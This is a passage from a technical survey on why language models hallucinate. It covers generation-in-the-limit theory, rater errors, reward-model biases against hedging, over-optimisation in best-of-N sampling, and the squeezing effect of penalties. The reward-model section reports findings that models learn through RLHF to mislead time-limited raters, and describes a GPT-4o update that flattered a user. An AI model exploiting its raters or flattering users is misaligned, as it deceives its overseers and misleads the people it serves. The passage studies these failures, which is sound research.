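In their version of the game, the training examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string in $K$ some chance. A generator is consistent if, as the training data grow, the probability that it can output anything false or already seen falls to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string in $K$ rises to one. A generator with both properties can eventually output every unseen string in $K$ and nothing else.

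Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no model that generates text one token at a time can have both properties for a collection that a learner cannot identify. If such a model existed, a learner that suspected a candidate language of being too large could check whether the model can output each of its strings. An unseen string that the model cannot output would show that the candidate is too large. The model would thus supply the negative information that true examples lack, and the learner could identify $K$, which contradicts the assumption.

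That proof requires a way to decide whether a generator can output a given string, which can always be done for token-by-token models. Later work, including *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extended the result to generators in general, for collections that fail a variant of Angluin's condition.

This conflict appears in the integer game. After the opponent has revealed 0, 1, 2 and 3, a learner that only counts upwards avoids hallucinating, but it will miss every negative number if $K$ is the set of all integers. A learner that outputs −5 gains breadth if $K$ contains all the integers, but hallucinates if $K$ starts at 0.

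Negative examples remove the conflict because they make identification possible. Gold had already shown that a learner can identify any countable collection of languages if it receives true and false strings with correct labels. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each language listed before $K$ differs from $K$ on at least one string, and the label on that string rules it out. In the integer game, the single label "−1 is false" rules out the language of all integers and every language that starts at −1 or lower, which no number of true examples could do. Once the guess settles on $K$, the learner can generate from all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of random labelled examples.

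A learner can still achieve partial breadth without negative examples. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed measuring breadth as the share of $K$ that the learner eventually outputs, counting along a fixed ordering of its strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a learner given only true examples can achieve a breadth of one half for every countable collection, with only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more, because the rules forbid it to repeat strings that the opponent has already revealed.

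Another way to gain breadth is to tolerate rare errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets the learner output falsehoods forever, as long as their share of its output shrinks towards zero. The learner mostly makes safe guesses but sometimes takes risks. This helps when the opponent never reveals part of $K$, as real training data omit many facts. If the opponent reveals only 10% of $K$, the best known guarantee is a breadth of 5% for a learner that eventually stops making errors, and 90% for one whose errors continue but become vanishingly rare. The conflict between validity and breadth is therefore sharpest when a model must make no errors and leave nothing out.

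### How much a limited number of questions buys

The positive results for detection and breadth use a label for every possible statement, but developers can label only a limited number. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, introduced a version of the game suited to studying what a finite amount of feedback achieves. The learner can query whether a string of its choice belongs to $K$ and receives a truthful yes or no, with each "no" providing a negative example.

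In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) prove that if a learner can generate in the limit by asking any fixed number of questions, such as 1,000, then another method can do so without asking any.

The second method runs the first and answers its questions itself. It answers "no" to a question about a string unless that string has already appeared among the true examples. If a "no" is wrong, the string belongs to $K$, so the opponent will eventually reveal it. The second method then changes the answer to "yes" and reruns the first from the start. A new answer can change the later questions, but 1,000 questions allow only finitely many sequences of answers, and the second method never returns to a sequence it has abandoned. So it eventually stops changing answers, and from then on all its answers are correct.

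Unlimited questions can help a learner. Bai and colleagues construct a collection in which each language contains either every negative integer or every integer from some point upwards, plus any other integers. Without questions, the opponent can defeat every learner. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner outputs a number higher than any revealed so far. The opponent leaves that number out of $K$, reveals −1, and continues upwards from a point beyond it. By repeating this forever with −2, −3 and so on, the opponent reveals every negative integer, so $K$ belongs to the collection, and the learner outputs infinitely many falsehoods.

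A learner with unlimited questions can succeed by asking about −1, −2, −3 and so on while it outputs unseen negative integers. If every answer is "yes", all its outputs are true. If one answer is "no", then $K$ must contain every integer from some point upwards, and the learner can switch permanently to counting upwards. No fixed number of "yes" answers can prove that $K$ contains every negative integer, because the next answer could always be "no".

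This collection is uncountable, since no list can include every choice of "any other integers". It has to be, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm succeeds for every countable collection without asking any questions. Any collection of languages that computer programs can define is countable, so the gap between finite and unlimited feedback has little direct bearing on practice. Unlimited questions do help with harder goals. Bai and colleagues show that unlimited questions let a learner identify any countable collection, which true examples alone usually do not.

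Results "in the limit" also don't account for how long the learner takes. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) study how many distinct examples guarantee that the learner never errs again, requiring one number that holds whichever language is true and whatever order the opponent chooses. They consider only finite collections of languages and find that a few questions can sometimes exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

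The difficulty comes from languages that overlap in only finitely many strings. Suppose two candidates share exactly 1,000 strings, and the opponent reveals only those. Until all 1,000 have been revealed, the learner can safely output a shared string it hasn't seen. After that, every unseen string belongs to at most one of the two languages, so the learner has to guess. The learner therefore needs one more example than the number of strings in the largest finite overlap among the candidates.

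For partially ordered languages, the size of that overlap has a simple upper bound. Each such language has a small machine that recognises it by reading a string one symbol at a time and moving between a fixed number of states. The machine can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. For example, ten of these languages could be written with two symbols and have machines with at most three states each, and all ten machines could read the same string.

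If the overlap is finite, every symbol in a shared string must move at least one machine to a new state. Otherwise, repeating that symbol would produce infinitely many shared strings. Each machine can change state at most twice, so a shared string has at most $10 \times 2 = 20$ symbols. There are $2^{21} - 1$ strings of up to 20 symbols, counting the empty string, so $2^{21}$ examples are always enough.

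To use a question well, the learner picks a string that belongs to one of two remaining candidates and not to the other. Either answer rules out at least one of them. After four questions at most six candidates remain, a shared string has at most $6 \times 2 = 12$ symbols, and the bound falls to $2^{13}$. For $|\mathcal{C}|$ languages, machines with at most $s$ states, $|\Sigma|$ symbols and $f$ questions, the bound is

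$$|\Sigma|^{(|\mathcal{C}| - f)(s-1) + 1}.$$

| Questions asked | Candidates left, at most | Examples that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 |
| 2 | 8 | $2^{17}$ = 131,072 |
| 4 | 6 | $2^{13}$ = 8,192 |
| 6 | 4 | $2^{9}$ = 512 |
| 8 | 2 | $2^{5}$ = 32 |

A ninth question would leave a single candidate, and the learner would need no examples at all.

These figures are upper bounds, so the number of examples the learner needs may be much lower and may fall less steeply. The bound is fairly tight for two languages with three-state machines. Butoi and Cotterell construct a pair that shares exactly 19 strings, so the learner needs 20 examples, while the bound is 32. They have no example this close to the bound for larger collections.

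They also give an example in which questions don't help until the last one. It has ten symbols and ten languages, and each string in the $i$-th language contains the $i$-th symbol any number of times and every other symbol exactly once. Any two of these languages share the same strings, the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten symbols. In the worst case each question rules out only one language, so after eight questions two languages remain, and they still share all of those orderings.

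The number of examples before the last possible error can also be too pessimistic a measure. Butoi and Cotterell cite a result by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold that, for any finite collection $\mathcal{C}$ of languages, some learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{C}|$ errors in total, rounded down, which is three errors for ten languages. For a user who cares how often a model is wrong, this bound is more informative than when the last error occurs.

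Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and Tzamos had studied a related problem in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018). Their learner keeps its false output low by asking a reasonable number of questions about whether examples are valid, but it needs a lot of computation.

### What the games assume

In all the games built on Gold's, every statement is either true or false, and every label or answer the learner receives is correct. The learner also knows the list of possible languages, which includes the true one. Developers have no such list for the real world.

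Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, because a detector that fails with error-free examples and unlimited computing power should not be expected to succeed with flawed examples and limited computing power. The simplifications also weaken the positive result, since a detector that succeeds with complete and correct labels may fail with the labels that people actually provide. They report that their results also hold for randomly drawn examples, so the impossibility result does not depend on an opponent choosing the worst possible order.

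The damage done by false examples among the supposedly true ones depends on the collection of languages. For a finite collection, Butoi and Cotterell find that up to $k$ false examples raise the bound by only $k$ times the number of languages. With ten languages, a hundred false examples would add 1,000 to the bound. But Bai and colleagues construct an uncountable collection for which a single false example makes generation impossible.

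Most of the games also leave out prompts, though this seems to matter less. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to a learner that must continue a given prompt, and Butoi and Cotterell find that adding prompts does not change the bound for partially ordered languages.

The learner in the generation games cannot abstain. It must output a new string at every step, even when it cannot tell from the examples which strings are true. A chatbot in that position can say "I don't know", which gives up breadth on that question but adds no falsehood.

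Butoi and Cotterell consider their assumptions reasonable for constrained generation, in which a model's output must fit a fixed format or grammar. In that setting, only a few languages are candidates, and a program can check any output correctly with little computation. A person usually has to check a birthday or a biography, and may make mistakes.

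## Where false answers escape the reward model

The theorems on detection assume that every label is correct and that every false statement eventually receives one. Preference training guarantees neither, because raters overlook errors and sometimes compare two false answers. The reward model can then give wrong scores to answers that nobody compared, and training can push the policy towards those answers.

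### What raters miss

Checking facts is hard even for people who can search the web. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their verdicts matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, from five or six ratings on average, raised this to 80.6%. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, individual accuracy was 82.7%. These figures combine two kinds of mistake, accepting false sentences and rejecting true ones, so they don't show how many false sentences the raters missed.

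Specialist training does not always help people detect false answers. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with only 55% accuracy, and 44.2% on complex clinical material.

Raters' mistakes about whether answers are true can lead them to prefer false ones. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a false one, judges each separately, and is right about each 75% of the time. She judges both correctly in 56.25% of cases and both incorrectly in 6.25%. In the other 37.5%, she judges both true or both false, so she has to choose between them on some other basis. If she chooses at random, the false answer wins 25% of all comparisons. If she chooses the answer that sounds more confident, and that is the false one, it wins 43.75%.

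Neither figure is enough to make a reward model trained on many such comparisons score the false answer higher. If raters break ties by coin toss, the true answer leads by $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. If they break ties in favour of the more confident answer, the lead shrinks to about 0.25. The order reverses only when raters prefer the false answer more than half the time. For a rater who breaks ties by tone, that happens when her accuracy on each answer falls below about 71%. Jain and colleagues found that individual raters were 69.3% accurate on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. At that accuracy, the confident falsehood would win 52% of the time.

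*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that people perceived fewer factual errors in more assertive answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that models can learn to exploit raters' weaknesses during training. After RLHF, people with limited time approved more wrong answers, even though the model had become no better at the tasks.

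More recent experiments support this. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions in two rounds, and some saw a language model's answer in between. Among people who saw only the answer, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and average confidence from 67% to 78%. Among those who also saw how confident the model claimed to be, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%. Seeing the model's stated confidence therefore added about 5 points to people's confidence but only about 2 to their accuracy. The participants answered questions rather than ranking answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

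Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave raters the AI fact-checker's help on the 280 difficult sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, showing raters the verdict, reasoning and evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 86%. When the verdict was wrong, the same display made them significantly less accurate than raters with no help. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not measurably lower it on the others. This benefit disappeared in the later round with more practised raters, where showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy overall.

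Language models now supply many preference labels, and they make mistakes too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a benchmark question about business etiquette in Japan with two candidate answers, a short, accurate one and a 13-item list that claimed women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, the reverse of the actual norm. GPT-4 rated the list higher, and the benchmark recorded it as the better answer.

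AI raters do not always favour a confident tone, however. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V rated answers about images. When paired answers were similar in length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" and "suggests", as the rejected ones. This preference could discourage confident falsehoods if the hedges reflect real doubt, but if they are only a matter of style, a policy can learn to raise its score by adding "likely" to a false answer.

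### Pairs with no true answer

Even a rater who knows every fact cannot choose a true answer if neither answer is true. Suppose a model does not know Kalai's birthday and, when asked for it, gives a false date 90% of the time and abstains the other 10%. If developers sample two answers, both are false 81% of the time. Only 18% of pairs contain one false date and one "I don't know", the comparison that could teach the reward model to favour abstention. Sampling more answers to each prompt helps, but not reliably. With four answers, the smallest number ranked for InstructGPT, there is still a 66% chance that all are false. With nine, the chance is 39%.

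Training a reward model on a pair of false answers can make it score one of them above "I don't know". A very simple reward model might store a separate score for each answer, starting at 0. A rater compares two false answers, "15 June" and "3 July", and picks "15 June", perhaps because the sentence reads better. Training raises the score of "15 June" and lowers that of "3 July" by the same amount. "I don't know" stays at 0, so "15 June" now scores above it, although no rater ever preferred it to abstention. The loss depends only on the difference between the two dates' scores, so training on this comparison can't lower both.

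If raters choose between false dates at random, they pick each date about as often as they reject it, and the effects cancel out over many labels. A consistent preference is more damaging. If raters tend to pick the more detailed false answer, the reward model can learn to score detail highly, even on questions that no rater has seen.

Such pairs occur even in benchmarks whose winning answers are supposed to be correct. Land and Bikel describe a problem from RM-Bench, a test for reward models, that asks for the fraction equal to 0.72666…, with the 6 repeating. The correct answer is 109/150, but the benchmark labels 242/333 the winner and 8/11 the loser. The winner is closer to the correct value, but Land and Bikel judge that the loser's working has fewer mistakes, so it is unclear what a reward model should learn from the label.

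Another case, from the benchmark JudgeBench, is a problem about how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path after the hawk drops it. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key gives 198.7 because the makers of an earlier benchmark introduced an error when they converted the problem to multiple choice. The two candidate answers were 198.7 and 202.7, both wrong, and 198.7 was labelled the better one because it matched the key.

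Raters could report that both answers are false if the labelling form let them. For *REPA* (2025), a Russian-language dataset, three annotators compared each pair of answers and chose one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad. But the standard reward-model loss needs a winner and a loser, so it can't use "both are bad" directly. Developers could turn each such label into two pairs, in which each false answer loses to "I don't know". This would train the reward model to score abstention above both answers with little extra work for the raters, though they would still have to recognise that both answers were false.

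### How well reward models judge facts

RewardBench 2 includes a test of how well reward models judge the accuracy of factual answers. Malik and colleagues collected 475 factual prompts from people's conversations with chatbots and paired each one with four answers, only one of them accurate. A reward model passes an item if it gives the accurate answer the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of the time.

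To build the items, the researchers sampled some answers normally and others from models told to insert subtle errors. One planted error is a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, in an answer about the rules of cricket. GPT-4o then judged which answers were accurate. As a second check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four answers, and the researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This probably removed many bad labels, but it may also have removed some of the hardest questions.

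In the 2025 results, factuality scores in the main table ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 87.2% for LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a judge model from Contextual AI. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. The general-purpose models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current language models judge. Dedicated reward models have changed less. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, scored 84.6% on factuality and had the highest overall average. It still led the benchmark's leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it for *One Bias After Another*.

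With a score of 84.6%, the model fails on 15.4% of prompts. In each failure, one to three of the three false answers outscore the true one, so false answers score higher than true ones in 5.1% to 15.4% of individual comparisons. Coverage is a stricter standard because it also requires false answers to score below "I don't know", which the factuality test does not check.

The errors that matter most in training are the natural ones a policy makes, and these may be harder to catch than a reward model's test score suggests. When Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the test, reward models did worst on the version in which all the wrong answers were natural errors, and were better at spotting errors that a model had planted on purpose. The final test mixes both kinds because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items.

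Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong too. Land and Bikel looked for bad labels by collecting the choices of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so a label is suspect if agreement falls as ability rises. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which very strong models always agree with the label and one in which they never do, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

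This method flagged 37 of the 380 RewardBench 2 factuality items they analysed. They then read the 20 with the strongest signals and found that about half were mislabelled. In the rest, either the label was right and the models had favoured a smoother wrong answer, or both answers were defensible. One confirmed mislabel has the prompt "Describe frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled best says that Venus is hot, while a rejected answer says so too and then describes the imaginary frozen planet.

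About 10 confirmed errors in 380 items is under 3%, and even the full 37 would be under 10%, so wrong labels can't explain all the failures of a model that gets 15.4% of items wrong. Wrong labels may even have helped the leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On the preference benchmarks as a whole, it matched 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have favoured versions that did well on them. They could not tell which because the data are not public.

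Land and Bikel also found that, relative to their overall ability, reward models did better on preference benchmarks than on multiple-choice math tests. The differences were modest but consistent, as one would expect if preference training taught style more readily than correctness.

Fein and colleagues tested that possibility for expressions of doubt. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some right and wrong answers to test questions. A reward model that can identify the correct answer should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. "I don't know" expresses even more doubt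 than a hedge, so reward models may penalize it similarly, though the study did not test this.

They could remove much of this bias without retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as the direction $p$ that represents hedging, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each answer's vector that lies in that direction:

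$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

After this correction, the reward models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they distinguished correct answers from false ones, but now scored hedged answers higher on questions where they did not. The models therefore contained some usable information about their own uncertainty, which the bias had hidden.

Reducing one bias in the training data can create another. Several recent reward models were trained on data that developers had curated to stop the models favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues tested these models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers that averaged 171 words and padded versions that averaged 477. The models penalised the padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer higher than a longer correct one.

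Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences of the people they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements and found that the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more often than people did. This is compatible with a bias against hedging, because a vague answer need not sound uncertain.

Reward models trained on correctness labels instead of preferences also miss false answers. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a Tencent search engine. Annotators used web searches and reference works to mark every sentence of the answers as correct or incorrect. The reward models trained on these labels identified the worst answer to a question only 32% to 37% of the time.

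About 87% of the labels were "correct", so a model could do well on average by approving nearly everything. When Ma and colleagues added reinforcement learning that simply rewarded correct verdicts, their reward model became worse at finding false sentences. It improved on both main measures only after they added an extra reward for catching a false sentence and an extra penalty for missing one.

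A reward model's usefulness also depends on which policy it trains. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Nine reward models from the Tülu family, trained on similar prompts, raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had higher RewardBench 2 scores than any of the nine, but the policies they trained reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Llama Instruct and Tülu descend from the same base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to reduce the gains. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend building the reward model from the same lineage as the policy.

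That advice may make false answers harder to catch, though this is an inference that Malik and colleagues did not test. If neither model has learned Kalai's birthday, the policy will guess and the reward model will be unable to detect that the guess is wrong. Models with a shared lineage are more likely to lack the same facts. Malik and colleagues did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which would include its mistakes. Choosing an unrelated reward model might not help much, because models trained on similar web text will tend to lack the same rare facts.

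### How optimisation finds the missed errors

A reward model that catches nearly all false answers can still train a policy that gives almost only false answers. The reason is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is no longer a good measure of quality.

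In best-of-N sampling, a model produces $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the model gives a false birthday 90% of the time and abstains 10% of the time, and the reward model scores 95% of the false answers below "I don't know" and 5% above it. Each sample is then a missed falsehood with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, a caught falsehood with probability 0.855, and an abstention with probability 0.1.

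The selected answer is false in two situations. Either at least one of the $N$ samples is a missed falsehood, which outscores everything else, or all $N$ samples are caught falsehoods, so there is no abstention to choose. The total probability is

$$P(\text{false}) = 1 - 0.955^N + 0.855^N.$$

A perfect marker would score every false answer below "I don't know", so it would select a falsehood only if all $N$ samples were false, which has probability $0.9^N$. The table compares the two. Its average scores are based on assumed scores of 3 for a missed falsehood, 2 for an abstention and −1 for a caught falsehood.

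| Samples, $N$ | False answers, imperfect reward model | False answers, perfect marker | Average score, imperfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 0.6 |
| 11 | 58% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 60% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 64 | 95% | 0.1% | 2.9 |

Drawing more samples at first reduces false answers, because the imperfect reward model usually finds an abstention and picks it over the falsehoods it can detect. The rate of false answers is lowest at 11 samples. Beyond that, the chance of drawing at least one falsehood that the reward model misses grows faster than the remaining benefit. With 64 samples, the model is wrong more often than with one. Its average score keeps rising, however, and is the highest in the table at 64 samples, so a developer who tracked only the score would miss the increase in false answers.

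The reward model catches 95% of the original model's false answers, but selection changes which false answers reach the user. Among the false answers selected from 16 samples, the reward model misses about 86%. At 64 samples, it misses practically all of them. A test on the model's ordinary output would still show a 95% catch rate.

Better coverage delays the reversal and makes it less severe, but does not prevent it. If the reward model caught 99% of false answers, the rate would fall to 26% at 24 samples, then climb back to 44% at 64 and 90% at 256.

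The example is deliberately harsh because the model never produces the true date. On many questions, some of the samples are correct, and using a reward model to pick the best one works well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each test question. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores generally chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87, and the factuality score was the best predictor. Over-optimisation is most dangerous on questions that the model can't answer, which are also the most likely to produce hallucinations.

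Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model itself and usually moves it further from the reference model. It can make rare answers common, including kinds that raters hardly ever saw when comparing samples. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so eager to agree that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if they give too much weight to support or confidence and too little to accuracy.

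Automated fact-checking can also be over-optimised. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the reward in one method, FactGRPO, rises with the number of filler claims in an answer.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and early stopping

One response is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers. In the birthday example, missed falsehoods make up 4.5% of the original model's answers but about 95% of the answers selected from 64 samples. A rater who checks the selected answers will find the reward model's mistakes about 21 times as often as one who checks the original model's answers. If the original model spreads its guesses evenly over the 364 wrong dates, the reward model misses about 18 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen labels could correct them all. But those labels would do little to help the reward model catch false answers about other people's birthdays.

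Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this approach in 2022, updating their reward models and policies roughly every week with new human feedback, and reported that it improved their models. They reported an improvement in general quality, so we can't tell how many missed falsehoods the new labels caught. Experiments by Malik and colleagues indirectly support keeping labels close to what the policy is doing. Two of their reward models had the right lineage but were trained on a different set of prompts. Policies trained with these two averaged 57.0 and 58.5, compared with at least 59.5 for policies trained with reward models that had matching prompts.

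Another approach is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, so that an answer must score well on all of them. Suppose two reward models each miss 5% of false answers, and an answer beats "I don't know" only if both score it higher. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of false answers are missed by both, and the rate of false answers at 64 samples drops from 95% to about 14%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the rate stays at 95%.

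Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) that using an ensemble of reward models reduces overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles do not eliminate it, because their models can share the same errors. For example, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, so an ensemble of those five would probably do the same.

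Developers can also stop training before quality begins to fall, if they can tell when that happens. Lambert describes a test by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other only to check it. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Developers can use this gap as a warning sign without collecting new human labels, but it can reveal only mistakes that the two models do not share. If raters throughout the dataset favoured confident falsehoods, both models would reward those falsehoods and both scores would keep rising.

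A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect. According to Lambert, it reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from that model, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Neither measure changes how the reward model ranks the answers. In the birthday example, even at the best stopping point, 11 samples, the answer is false 58% of the time. That rate would fall further only if the reward model scored more of the missed dates below "I don't know", or if the model abstained more often to begin with.

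## How a negative score changes what a model says

Imitation training gives a model answers to copy but never penalises the false answers it would give by itself. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this can teach a model to hallucinate. In an example from the talk, reported by The Decoder, a model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model already knows the title from pretraining, it learns to state what it knows. Otherwise, it learns to name a film anyway, and may do the same with other questions it can't answer.

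*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out the argument for questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, not for tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. The people who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has, so they can't avoid writing answers that use facts it lacks. Memorising such an answer does little harm, but if the model generalises from it, it learns to make things up. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and invented ones mostly score badly, so in the long run it does better by relying on what it knows or abstaining.

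Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", but he gives no proof, and the harm he describes depends on how a model generalises. A reader of his post objected that in the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, models trained only to imitate demonstrations hallucinated less than both base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that imitation led to less hallucination than reinforcement learning only for the largest model. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks. Their results therefore don't refute him, but they do show that imitation can reduce some kinds of hallucination.

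Imitating correct answers indirectly lowers the probability of false ones, because probabilities sum to one, but the effect on plausible errors can be small. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on new questions rose from 60% to 66%, but the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answers hardly fell.

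Imitation can even make answers more likely when the model was never trained to imitate them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small models on preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of other texts. Rephrasings of those answers, and even the rejected answers, became slightly more likely at first and less likely later. Random strings of words only became less likely. Preferred answers to other training questions became more likely throughout training, so a model might answer one question with text it learned for another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations.

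### One penalised answer

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. If option $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A real model chooses among tokens, but it is easier to start with a toy model that chooses among whole answers and can change each logit independently.

To penalise an answer $y$, training lowers $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising $z_y$ slightly increases this quantity at the rate $1 - p_y$, and raising any other logit $z_j$ decreases it at the rate $p_j$. Gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect, so a penalty with step size $\eta$ changes the logits by

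$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

A negative score lowers the logit of the penalised answer and raises each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. The most likely of the other answers therefore get the largest increase, whether they are true or false.

Suppose that, when asked for Kalai's birthday, the model answers "15 June" with probability 0.5, "3 July" with 0.3, "1 January" with 0.1 and "I don't know" with 0.1. Training then takes one step of size 1 against "3 July". That logit falls by 0.7, while "15 June" rises by 0.5 and the other two by 0.1 each. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change, and dividing by the new total of 1.194, gives

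$$\frac{\big(0.5\,e^{0.5},\;\; 0.3\,e^{-0.7},\;\; 0.1\,e^{0.1},\;\; 0.1\,e^{0.1}\big)}{1.194} \approx (0.69,\; 0.12,\; 0.09,\; 0.09).$$

The probability of "3 July" falls by more than half, but the probability of "15 June" rises by slightly more than "3 July" lost. Abstention falls from 10% to 9.3%, so the model is wrong slightly more often than before the penalty.

The result depends on which falsehood the penalty hits.

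| Answer penalised | "15 June" | "3 July" | "1 January" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| "15 June" | 32.6% | 43.6% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| "3 July" | 69.0% | 12.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| "1 January" | 59.7% | 29.3% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Abstention becomes more likely only when the penalty falls on the most likely false answer, and the least likely false answer is the worst one to penalise. Ren and Sutherland prove that part of this pattern holds in general. The penalised answer always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the remaining answers always becomes more likely, because its logit rises at least as much as any other. They call this shift of probability towards the most likely answer the squeezing effect.

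Squeezing is strongest when the penalised answer was already very unlikely. Suppose the model also gives "7 September" once in a thousand answers, and "15 June" correspondingly less often. A unit step against "7 September" frees less than 0.1 percentage points of probability, yet "15 June" gains almost 7 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the other answers, including "I don't know", which drops to 7.6%.

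A step of size 1 is large. A single step of 0.1 against "3 July" would raise abstention slightly, to 10.03%. But ten such steps would lower it to 8.7% and raise "15 June" to 72%, so small steps only delay the problem if training keeps penalising the same answer.

The same rule with its signs reversed describes imitation. One unit step towards "I don't know" raises its probability from 10% to 29% and cuts the false answers from 90% to 71%. On this question, a demonstration is far more effective than any of the penalties. But as Schulman and Goldberg pointed out, the person writing the demonstration can't tell whether the model knows the birthday.

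### Why fresh samples help

On-policy training samples a new answer at each step, so the penalised date can change. After the step against "3 July", the model answers "15 June" 69% of the time, so it will probably sample that date next. A unit step against "15 June" lowers its probability to 60% and raises abstention to 11.9%, higher than at the start.

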